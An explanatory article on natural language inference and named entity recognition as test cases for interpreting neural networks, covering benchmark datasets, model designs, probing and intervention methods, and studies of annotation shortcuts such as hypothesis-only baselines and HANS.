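# Natural language inference and named entity recognition as test cases for interpreting neural networks

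## What are entailment and entity-tagging models, and how are they studied from inside?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some papers still use its older name, recognising textual entailment. Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of marking the names in a text and the type of thing each one names, such as a person or a place. Neural networks now do both well, although nobody programs them with rules for either. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, which number from hundreds of thousands into the billions, using examples. A list of these parameters does not reveal whether the network has anything like a rule for negation or for surnames. Interpretability researchers develop methods for finding out, and they often try them on NLI and NER first.

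### Natural language inference

Each NLI example pairs a premise, which the reader takes as given, with a hypothesis, which the reader judges against the premise. The annotator instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) used the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as a premise and gave one hypothesis for each label.

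| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and fields are outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The caption leaves open both the dogs' age and the stick. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

These labels reflect what a typical reader would infer from the premise and ordinary knowledge of the world. Strict logic would not justify all of them, since a field could be under a stadium roof and the pets on the couch could be other animals. Annotators also need a convention about what the two sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by having both sentences describe the same photographed scene.

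Readers do not always agree on how to label a sentence pair. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, and all five matched for 58.3% of them. A single annotator's label agreed with the majority label 89% of the time, so a model with accuracy near 90% matches the majority about as often as one person does.

This work produced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Captions seldom involve time, belief or possibility, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has only five of these genres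 in its training data, so researchers can test a model both on the genres it was trained on ("matched") and on the other five ("mismatched").

When people write hypotheses to fit an assigned label, they leave patterns, known as annotation artifacts, that can reveal the label without the premise. Partly for that reason, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked people to write hypotheses that would fool a model. Each writer received a premise and a target label and kept proposing hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the permitted tries ran out. Other people then checked that the model was actually wrong. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples. The resulting dataset, ANLI, is much harder than its predecessors. A model that scored 91% on MultiNLI in 2019 scored 54% on ANLI, where guessing gives 33%.

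### Named entity recognition

An NER model gives every word a tag. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, use a four-word sentence as an illustration:

| Mark | Watney | visited | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC |

B marks the beginning of a name, I marks a word inside it, and O marks a word outside any name. The second part of the tag gives the type, here person or location. A mention is a stretch of words that names an entity, so "Mark Watney" is one mention and "Mars" is another.

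Entity taggers are scored on whole mentions, and a mention counts as correct only if its boundaries and type both match exactly. Precision is the share of the model's mentions that are correct, recall is the share of the true mentions that the model finds, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a text has two true mentions, and a tagger marks only "Watney" from a longer name but gets "Mars" right, its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5, usually written as 50. Plain accuracy over words is a poor measure here because a tagger that marked no names at all would still be right about most words in a news story.

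The most common English test data come from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. For this competition, annotators in Antwerp tagged Reuters news stories from 1996 by hand, using four types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous, which includes adjectives such as "Italian" and events such as a car rally. When one name sits inside another, they usually tagged only the larger one. Unlike the example above, the original files use B only where a name directly follows another of the same type.

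OntoNotes is larger and more varied. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013) contains news, broadcasts, telephone conversations and web text in English, Chinese and Arabic. Annotators marked 18 entity types and recorded grammar, word senses and which expressions refer to the same thing, according to *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2013). The types listed in T-NER's *Dataset Card for "tner/ontonotes5"* include dates, sums of money and works of art, and countries and cities are separate from other locations.

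| Dataset | Source of the text | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | photo captions | 3 | 570,152 pairs |
| MultiNLI | ten genres of English | 3 | about 433,000 pairs |
| ANLI | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 3 | about 169,000 pairs |
| CoNLL-2003 (English part) | Reuters news | 4 types | about 300,000 words |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (English part) | news, speech, web | 18 types | about 2.0 million words |

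### The models

All these models turn words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and pass them through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form another vector. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate vectors.

The recurrent sentence encoder is the oldest type. Bowman and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector after each word. The final vector represents the whole sentence as 100 numbers. The model encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, then a small classifier combines the two vectors and chooses a label. It reached 77.6% on SNLI. Adding up the word vectors, ignoring their order, gave 75.3%, so processing the words in sequence added only about two points.

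Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, did without sentence vectors. To label "Bob is awake" as following from a long sentence in which Bob cannot sleep, they argued, it is enough to line up "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". Their model works in three steps:

1. Attend. For each premise word a and hypothesis word b, the model computes a matching score F(a)·F(b), where F is a small network. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to build, for every word, a weighted mix of the words in the other sentence.
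2. Compare. A second network takes each word together with its mix and outputs a comparison vector.
3. Aggregate. The model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a final classifier chooses the label from the two sums.

With 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors, this model reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI while ignoring word order. This leads to some errors. For example, given a premise in which horses pull a carriage holding people and a dog, the model classified the statement that horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog as entailed.

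For NER the standard recurrent design was the BiLSTM-CRF. In the version that Lample and colleagues built, one LSTM runs through the sentence from the left and another from the right, so that each word's vector reflects the context on both sides. The input for each word combines a vector built from its spelling with one learned from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text. From these the network computes a score P for every possible tag of every word. The last layer, a conditional random field, adds a learned score A for each pair of neighbouring tags, and the score of a whole tag sequence y is

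score(y) = Σ P(word i, tag yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁).

The model outputs the tag sequence with the highest total score. Scoring tags jointly matters because some sequences make no sense. For example, I-PER, the inside of a person's name, cannot follow B-LOC, the start of a location.

Fine-tuned encoders displaced both designs. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first pretrained a network on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by having it predict hidden words from the context on both sides. They then fine-tuned it by adding one small output layer and training the entire network further on a labelled task. For NLI, premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence behind a special marker, and the output layer computes the label from the final vector at that marker. For tagging, it computes a label for each word from the final vector at that word. Words in the premise and hypothesis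 can affect one another's vectors in every layer, so there is no separate alignment step to inspect. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on MultiNLI. RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same kind, also appears often in interpretability studies.

A prompted large language model needs no training on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave several models each sentence pair and told them to answer with one word. For the open models, they took whichever of the three label words had the highest probability as the answer. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and 75.2% on ANLI, compared with 56.1% for a larger RoBERTa. Muse Glimmer 30B scored only 67.2% on MultiNLI, partly because it tended to give the same answer regardless of the input. Older and smaller models also do worse. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026)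 reports 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B, about ten points below the best fine-tuned models in its comparison.

In NER, prompting alone is weaker, at least with the small and older models for which there are scores. *DE-NER* (2026) reports an F1 of about 76 on CoNLL-2003 for GPT-4o-mini, and on German data *NER-D* (2026) reports averages between 43 and 51 for GPT-5.4 mini and several open models. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the annotators' conventions. In the *DE-NER* experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a plain prompt scored 91 on persons but 21 on the miscellaneous class, whose name doesn't make clear what it covers. Fine-tuning closes the gap. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained eight open language models to copy out the sentence with brackets around the names. These models averaged 93.6 on CoNLL-2003, compared with 91.7 for a BERT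 tagger. When the same models had to give each name's position as a character count, the average fell to 61.6. A language model's low score can therefore reflect the answer format more than a failure to recognise names.

### Probes, attribution and intervention

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. To test whether a tagger's vectors distinguish people from places, a researcher runs the tagger over thousands of sentences, records the vector at each name, and trains a probe to predict "person" or "place" from a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. If the probe does well on names outside its training data, the vectors contain the distinction. Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé applied probes of this type to both entailment and entity tagging in *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways*,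 using a recurrent encoder and a decomposable attention model for MultiNLI and two BiLSTM-CRF taggers for CoNLL-2003. They point out that the method can find only properties that someone has labeled beforehand.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a tagger's last layer might have two neurons, one active after a title such as "Dr" and the other active for any word with a capital letter. If the output layer multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 0, a probe for capital letters would score 100% on this layer, even though the second neuron has no effect on any tag. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass describe a similar gap in a real translation system. A probe could recover the tense from its sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but its translations had the right tense only 79%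 of the time. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Attribution gives each input word a score for its contribution to a prediction. One simple method deletes the words one at a time. Suppose a model assigns "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for the premise about running dogs and the hypothesis about pets sitting on the couch. Without "sitting" the probability drops to 0.60, and without "the" to 0.94, so "sitting" scores 0.35 and "the" 0.01. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's vector changes slightly. These scores show which words the prediction is sensitive to, but not how the model used them. The model may have compared "sitting" with "running" in the premise, or it may only have learned that "sitting" was common in contradictions in the training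 data. Another weakness of deletion is that it creates broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

Intervention means changing the model's internal state and observing what happens to the output. In the imaginary tagger, setting the capital-letter neuron to zero changes nothing, while setting the title neuron to zero can make the tagger miss "Dr Watney", so the tagger uses the title neuron and not the capital-letter one. Belinkov and Glass recount an early experiment on a recurrent network in which researchers used a probe that detected singular and plural, and adjusted an activation wherever the probe's answer was wrong. The network then got grammatical agreement right more often, and the effect lasted through the rest of the sentence, so the singular/plural information influenced the output.

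Interventions can also mislead. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that no real sentence produces, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the property under study. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by substituting the state that the model had on another input. If the output stays the same, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A change in output shows that the altered state matters, but researchers need further tests to establish what it represents.

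## Why do interpretability researchers choose these two tasks?

To establish what an internal state represents, a researcher first needs a guess to test. Some tasks supply better guesses than others, and some make it easier to notice when a guess is wrong. A task makes a good test case when:

- the model performs it well, because a failing model may have no mechanism to find;
- researchers can specify beforehand what the model might be computing;
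- they can write pairs of inputs that differ in a single relevant respect;
- they can easily measure a change in the output;
- the correct answers are reliable;
- somebody knows the model's true mechanism and can check an explanation against it.

NLI and NER meet the first four conditions fairly well, the fifth only partly and the sixth not at all.

### Knowledge from outside the network

Before neural networks took over, engineers built entity taggers from hand-written features, such as whether a word has a capital letter, contains a digit or is a noun. Belinkov and Glass describe much of the work on analysing language networks as a search for these older features inside the networks. Fiacco and colleagues took 50 features from the NER literature, and their probes predicted 13 of them with an F1 score above 0.90 out of 1.

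For NLI, the outside knowledge is closer to a theory. Natural logic, for example, derives entailments from relations between words. Some test sets also group sentence pairs by the kind of reasoning they require. Fiacco and colleagues used one of these to compare their two entailment models. Probes could identify the antonym pairs from the decomposable attention model's activations (F1 of 0.93) but not from the recurrent encoder's (0.38).

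This knowledge does not guarantee that the network works the same way. Fiacco and colleagues also looked for groups of neurons that were active together, and none matched a category closely. The best rank correlation between a group and a probe was 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suspected that the information their probes found was a by-product of some other computation.

Hand-specified features alone can nevertheless come close to a neural network's accuracy on a controlled dataset. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) fed 17 features, covering word relations, negation and sentence similarity, into a simple classifier. On the entailment and contradiction pairs of SICK, a corpus of controlled sentences, the classifier scored 96% and RoBERTa scored 98%. A network could therefore solve most of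 SICK with something like these features, although equal accuracy is no evidence that it does. SICK leaves out idioms and complicated names, which makes it easier than ordinary text.

### Few labels, in two arrangements

Natural language inference has three possible labels, so a researcher can measure an intervention's effect by how much it changes the difference between two label scores. For example, the premise "A blonde woman is walking" entails the hypothesis "A person is walking", but contradicts "A man is walking" if both sentences describe the same walker. The researcher runs the model on both pairs, copies its internal state at "man" into the run with "person", and records how much the contradiction score rises relative to the entailment score. If the model answered in free text, the researcher would have to judge many possible wordings.

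Having few labels also has two drawbacks. An intervention that merely scrambled the model's state could still produce the expected label about a third of the time. Different cues can also produce the same label. For example, an antonym, a negation or a wrong number can each lead to "contradiction", so the label alone does not show which one the model detected.

The two tasks complement each other. An NLI model gives one label to a pair of sentences, and that label may depend on any word in either. An NER model labels each word, so the researcher knows which vector to inspect first and can check whether changing one name disturbs the tags of the others. But NER requires much less combining of information. Belinkov and Glass found that NLI and machine translation were by far the most common subjects of challenge sets, which are test sets built around chosen phenomena. They attribute this partly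 to the fact that both tasks require inference at various linguistic levels. The reasons to choose NER have more to do with its word-by-word labels and its long history of hand-built features.

### The phenomena each task exposes

In the NLI examples below, the walking pair comes from Torres-Moreno and colleagues, and the hummingbird pair comes from a diagnostic set in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018).

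| Phenomenon | Premise | Hypothesis | Label | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | The shop is open. | The shop is closed. | contradiction | One word has the opposite meaning, and the rest is identical. |
| Category words | A blonde woman is walking. | A person is walking. | entailment | Every woman is a person. With the sentences swapped, the label is neutral. |
| Negation | I have never seen a hummingbird. | I have never seen a hummingbird not flying. | entailment | Under "never", the general claim entails the more specific one. |
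| Quantifiers | All the guests left early. | Some guests left early. | entailment | "All" supports "some", but "some" does not support "all". |
| Numbers | Three dogs are barking. | At least two dogs are barking. | entailment | The numbers differ, but the sentences are compatible. |
| Word order | The lawyer thanked the judge. | The judge thanked the lawyer. | neutral | The words are the same, but the roles are reversed. |

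The decomposable attention model ignores word order, so it has to give the hypothesis in the last row the same label as an exact copy of the premise.

| Phenomenon in NER | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals and word shape | "She joined Apple" and "She ate an apple" | The capital marks the company. In "Vincent van Gogh", however, the lowercase "van" is part of the name. |
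| Where a mention starts and ends | "the Bank of England" | This is one organisation. A tagger that marks only "England" gets both the boundary and the type wrong. |
| Context cues | "Dr Korrin resigned" and "the road to Korrin" | The neighbouring words give the type of a name that the model has never seen. |
| Names with several types | "Washington wrote to his wife" and "It snowed in Washington" | The same spelling names a person and a place. |
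| A country name used for its team | "Japan beat Syria 2–1" | The names refer to teams, but the CoNLL-2003 annotators usually tagged them as locations. |

The team example tests knowledge of an annotation rule as much as knowledge of language. A tagger that used the context to work out that "Japan" means a football team might well label it "organisation" and be marked wrong.

### Recasting and the GLUE diagnostic set

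Ordinary NLI datasets mix these phenomena, so a high score doesn't show which of them a model can handle. In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by turning the annotations of existing datasets into NLI pairs, a method called recasting. Their Diverse NLI Collection contains about 570,000 pairs from 13 datasets. More than half of the pairs concern names, and others concern puns or whether an event happened.

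Researchers have recast NER as NLI by keeping the original sentence as the premise and generating hypotheses of the form "[name] is a [type]". For example, "Mark Watney visited Mars" entails "Mars is a location" but not "Mars is a person". This takes little work and avoids the annotation artifacts of handwritten hypotheses.

Other patterns that give away the answer remain, however. A recurrent model trained on the recast NER pairs scored 92.5%, but a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise, scored 91.5%. Guessing gives 50%. Poliak and colleagues point to names such as Hong Kong, which occurs 130 times in the training data and is always a location. A model could do well by remembering each name's usual type, without reading the sentence around it. The pairs about events were a better test, because the full model scored 83.1% on them and the hypothesis-only classifier 69.1%.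 Recasting NER also supplies the boundaries of each name, so the model no longer has to find them.

For the GLUE diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues wrote the pairs by hand. GLUE itself is a collection of nine language tasks for comparing models. The diagnostic set follows FraCaS, a 1996 test suite of roughly 300 problems by linguists, which is too small to support general conclusions, according to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025). Wang and colleagues worked in three steps:

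1. They found a sentence in news, Reddit, Wikipedia or academic papers that they could easily adapt to show a chosen phenomenon.
2. They edited it in two slightly different ways to make a pair, keeping most of the words the same.
3. They labelled the pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise.

This produced 1,100 labelled examples covering more than 30 phenomena in four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic and knowledge. Named entities fall under word meaning. To check for annotation artifacts, Wang and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI and ran them on the new pairs. The classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

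These properties suit interpretability work because the two members of a pair differ in little besides the phenomenon. But many phenomena have only a few dozen of the 1,100 examples. Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing a model's scores across categories, since one category's examples may be harder than another's. They recommend comparing different models on the same category.

### Disputed and mistaken labels

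An experiment on a sentence pair is hard to interpret if people cannot agree on the answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, chose about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They collected 100 new labels for each pair and called the result ChaosNLI. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The pairs whose label changed make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

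Some of the original labels seem to result from having too few annotators. Three of five annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". Annotators disagree more on other pairs. Exactly half thought it followed that a person gliding under a parachute at sunrise was "falling to safety", and adding more annotators would not settle a case like that.

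The models of the time were almost perfect on pairs with high agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by experimenting only on pairs that nearly everyone labels the same way, but they then learn nothing about how models treat ambiguity.

Some of the labels in CoNLL-2003 are wrong. One headline in the English test data reports a lucky win for Japan and a surprise defeat for China, and the official tags make Japan a location and China a person. Wang, Shang and colleagues found mistakes in about 5.4% of the test sentences when they corrected the data for *CrossWeigh* (2019). The best taggers have an F1 near 94, so some of their remaining errors will be errors in the labels. These mistakes matter less for interventions, which compare a model's output with its own earlier output, than for probes, which learn directly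 from the labels.

### Models with a known mechanism

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how a trained entailment model or tagger works, so when two methods explain it differently, researchers have no known answer to check them against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by building networks instead of training them. It compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind BERT and today's large language models.

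One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled network works in two steps:

1. A layer that treats each position separately marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention layer, which moves information between positions, averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

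Each of these two quantities has its own place in the network's 14-number vectors. A researcher can use an interpretability method to search for the marks for "x" and then look up whether it found them. Other programs sort numbers or check that brackets match.

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, assembled 121 such programs with their compiled networks. They explain that a method that can interpret trained networks should also work on these much simpler ones, so failure is evidence against the method. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because compiled weights are far sparser and tidier than trained ones. For the same reason, they advise against using the collection to develop new methods.

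Compiled networks cannot replace NLI and NER as test cases, because Tracr can only compile a program that someone has written. Nobody can write a complete program for entailment, which is one reason people train networks to recognize it.

### The tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a shared benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models. It has four main tasks:

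- choosing the right name to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to";
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated;
- answering multiple-choice questions from school science.

One part of the benchmark adds RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. All the tasks come with fixed pairs of inputs for interchange interventions. In the addition task, for example, the model computes 17 + 25, and the researcher replaces the state thought to hold the carried 1 with the corresponding state from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If that state does hold the carried 1, the answer drops from 42 to 32.

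| Test case | Where the guesses come from | Correct answers | True mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | natural logic, diagnostic sets | sometimes disputed | unknown |
| NER | hand-built features, annotation rules | some mistakes | unknown |
| Tracr programs | the program itself | exact | known |
| Addition in MIB | school arithmetic | exact | unknown |

The addition results show that a sensible guess about how a model solves a task may be wrong. Every method Mueller and colleagues tried did poorly at locating the carried 1. In Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance, and in Llama 3.1 the best method produced the expected answer 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that these models may not carry at all, or may store the carried digit in a form the methods cannot detect. Guesses based on natural logic or old NER features could be wrong in the same way.

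The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes neither NLI nor NER. Its closest task to NER is RAVEL, which tests what a model knows about a city, not whether the model recognises a word as a city's name. MIB's colour questions resemble very easy entailment problems. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used the same tasks for a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

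The omission fits a wider shift in the field. The history of interpretability in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the peak of probing for linguistic information between 2016 and 2019. Later work on language models turned to narrower behaviours, such as completing sentences with the right name and adding numbers. Most work on entailment and entity tagging dates from the earlier period, although new studies continue to appear.

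As a result, a method's rank in MIB is not direct evidence of how well it would explain an entailment model or a tagger, and findings from NLI and NER can't be placed on MIB's shared scale. Mueller and colleagues chose the two kinds of multiple-choice question because interpretability researchers had seldom studied them, and they warn that reusing the same tasks can lead to methods that work only on those tasks. NLI and NER could still help test whether methods developed for arithmetic and name completion work on other tasks. The models would first have to perform well enough on NLI and NER, since Arad and colleagues consider only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Gemma 2 9B would meet that threshold on MultiNLI, but most of the models in MIB are much smaller.

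## How much of an entailment benchmark can be solved by shortcuts?

A high score on SNLI or MultiNLI is a reason to look for an inference mechanism inside a model only if the score is hard to reach without one. In 2018, two research groups checked this by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. These classifiers have no premise to infer from, so they should do no better than always giving the most common label, which scores about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

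On SNLI and MultiNLI, a classifier given only the hypothesis does much better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf classifier using only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the matched part of MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MultiNLI, and it beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to fit a label.

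Some gains are less of a concern because they come from general knowledge. One of the ten datasets contains hypotheses about whether somebody or something was sentient, and the classifier needed no premise to correctly reject the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient.

### How annotators' habits produce the cues

The SNLI annotators had to write a lot of sentences quickly, and many of them found the same easy ways to do it. The percentages below, from Poliak and colleagues, show how often a hypothesis containing a given word has a particular label.

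| Label | Words that point to it in SNLI | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | "instrument" (90%), "least" (90%) | Replace a guitar with an instrument, or an exact number with "at least". |
| neutral | "tall" (93%), "because" (83%) | Add a detail or a reason that the caption leaves open. |
| contradiction | "nobody" (100%), "asleep" (91%), "cat" (84%) | Deny that anyone is there, put the person to sleep, or turn the dog into a cat. |

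Sleep is convenient because the captions mostly describe activities that a sleeping person cannot be doing. "Nobody" is just as convenient. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of an annotator who read about a boy in a large pool and wrote that nobody is in a pool.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" are typical of entailment and that clauses of purpose are typical of neutral, as in the instructions' example about two running dogs. Sentence length is also a cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

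The individual examples can still be correct. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption, but "nobody" is a cue for contradiction because it hardly ever occurs in hypotheses with another label. Deleting such examples does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if you remove every contradiction containing "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels.

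To test whether full models benefit from the cues, the same researchers divided the test data into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The decomposable attention model scored 92.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 85.3% and 55.8%. A model that relies on the cues would be expected to show such a gap, although the hard pairs may also be harder in other ways.

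A cue in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it. For instance, *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, trained with premises but tested without them, scored about 35% on MultiNLI, no better than always choosing the most common label. But a missing premise is unlike anything in the training data, and a model that responds by giving nearly every pair the same label will score about 35% whatever it normally relies on.

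In a more direct test, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026, *UNMASK*) had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a cue without changing the correct label, then measured how much this lowered the classifier's probability for the label the cue suggested. Of ten cues they found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that combination had an odds ratio of about 10 in the data. The rewriting often removed several cues together, so the measured effect of any one cue is an upper limit.

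### HANS and the word-overlap heuristics

Hypothesis-only classifiers cannot detect shortcuts that involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were learning to say "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They defined three versions of this heuristic:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words.
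- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

Each version includes the ones below it as special cases. All three usually work on MultiNLI, where few training examples contradict them.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | MultiNLI examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
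| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

The HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The heuristics it tests give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. Because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these sentences, HANS merges them into "non-entailment", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

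BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where they fail, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The decomposable attention model scored 1% to 3% where the heuristics fail.

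People also find HANS difficult, but without this imbalance between the two labels. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, and three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network. Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects in tasks that require it, but little in MultiNLI requires it to. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's HANS accuracy rose to almost 100%. Part of this gain came from learning the pairs' templates. In one experiment, they left out passive sentences that entail their active form ("The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors") but kept the passives that do not. BERT then misclassified every example of the omitted type, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

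Pretraining also affects HANS scores. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training on MultiNLI, and BERT scored 52.4%. Scores also vary between training runs of the same model.

### Removing whole classes of words

Do large language models also benefit from MultiNLI's shortcuts? Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight of them, along with fine-tuned encoders, by deleting words that a human reader would need. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, then removes every word of a chosen class from both sentences. Take this contradiction from SNLI, whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks:

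| Version | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Original | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |
| Nouns removed | A is not taking for any of her. |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | woman is taking money sticks |

The hypothesis makes little sense without its nouns, but it still contains the "not" that hints at contradiction. Keeping only the nouns and verbs preserves more of the content but removes the "not".

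To compare models with different starting points, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

R is the percentage of a model's above-chance score that remains when the sentences are altered. It equals 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c), where s_clean is the score on the original sentences, s_pert the score on the altered ones, and c the score from guessing. R is 100 if the score doesn't drop and 0 if it drops to the level of guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on the original MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns, and guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

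Raw accuracy can understate a language model's performance, because altering the sentences often biases the model towards one label. When the sentences had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs, and its R would be 22 based on raw accuracy. The researchers corrected for this bias by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs before choosing the highest-scoring label, which raised R to 49. They could not do this for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, which returned no label scores.

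| Model | R without nouns, MultiNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

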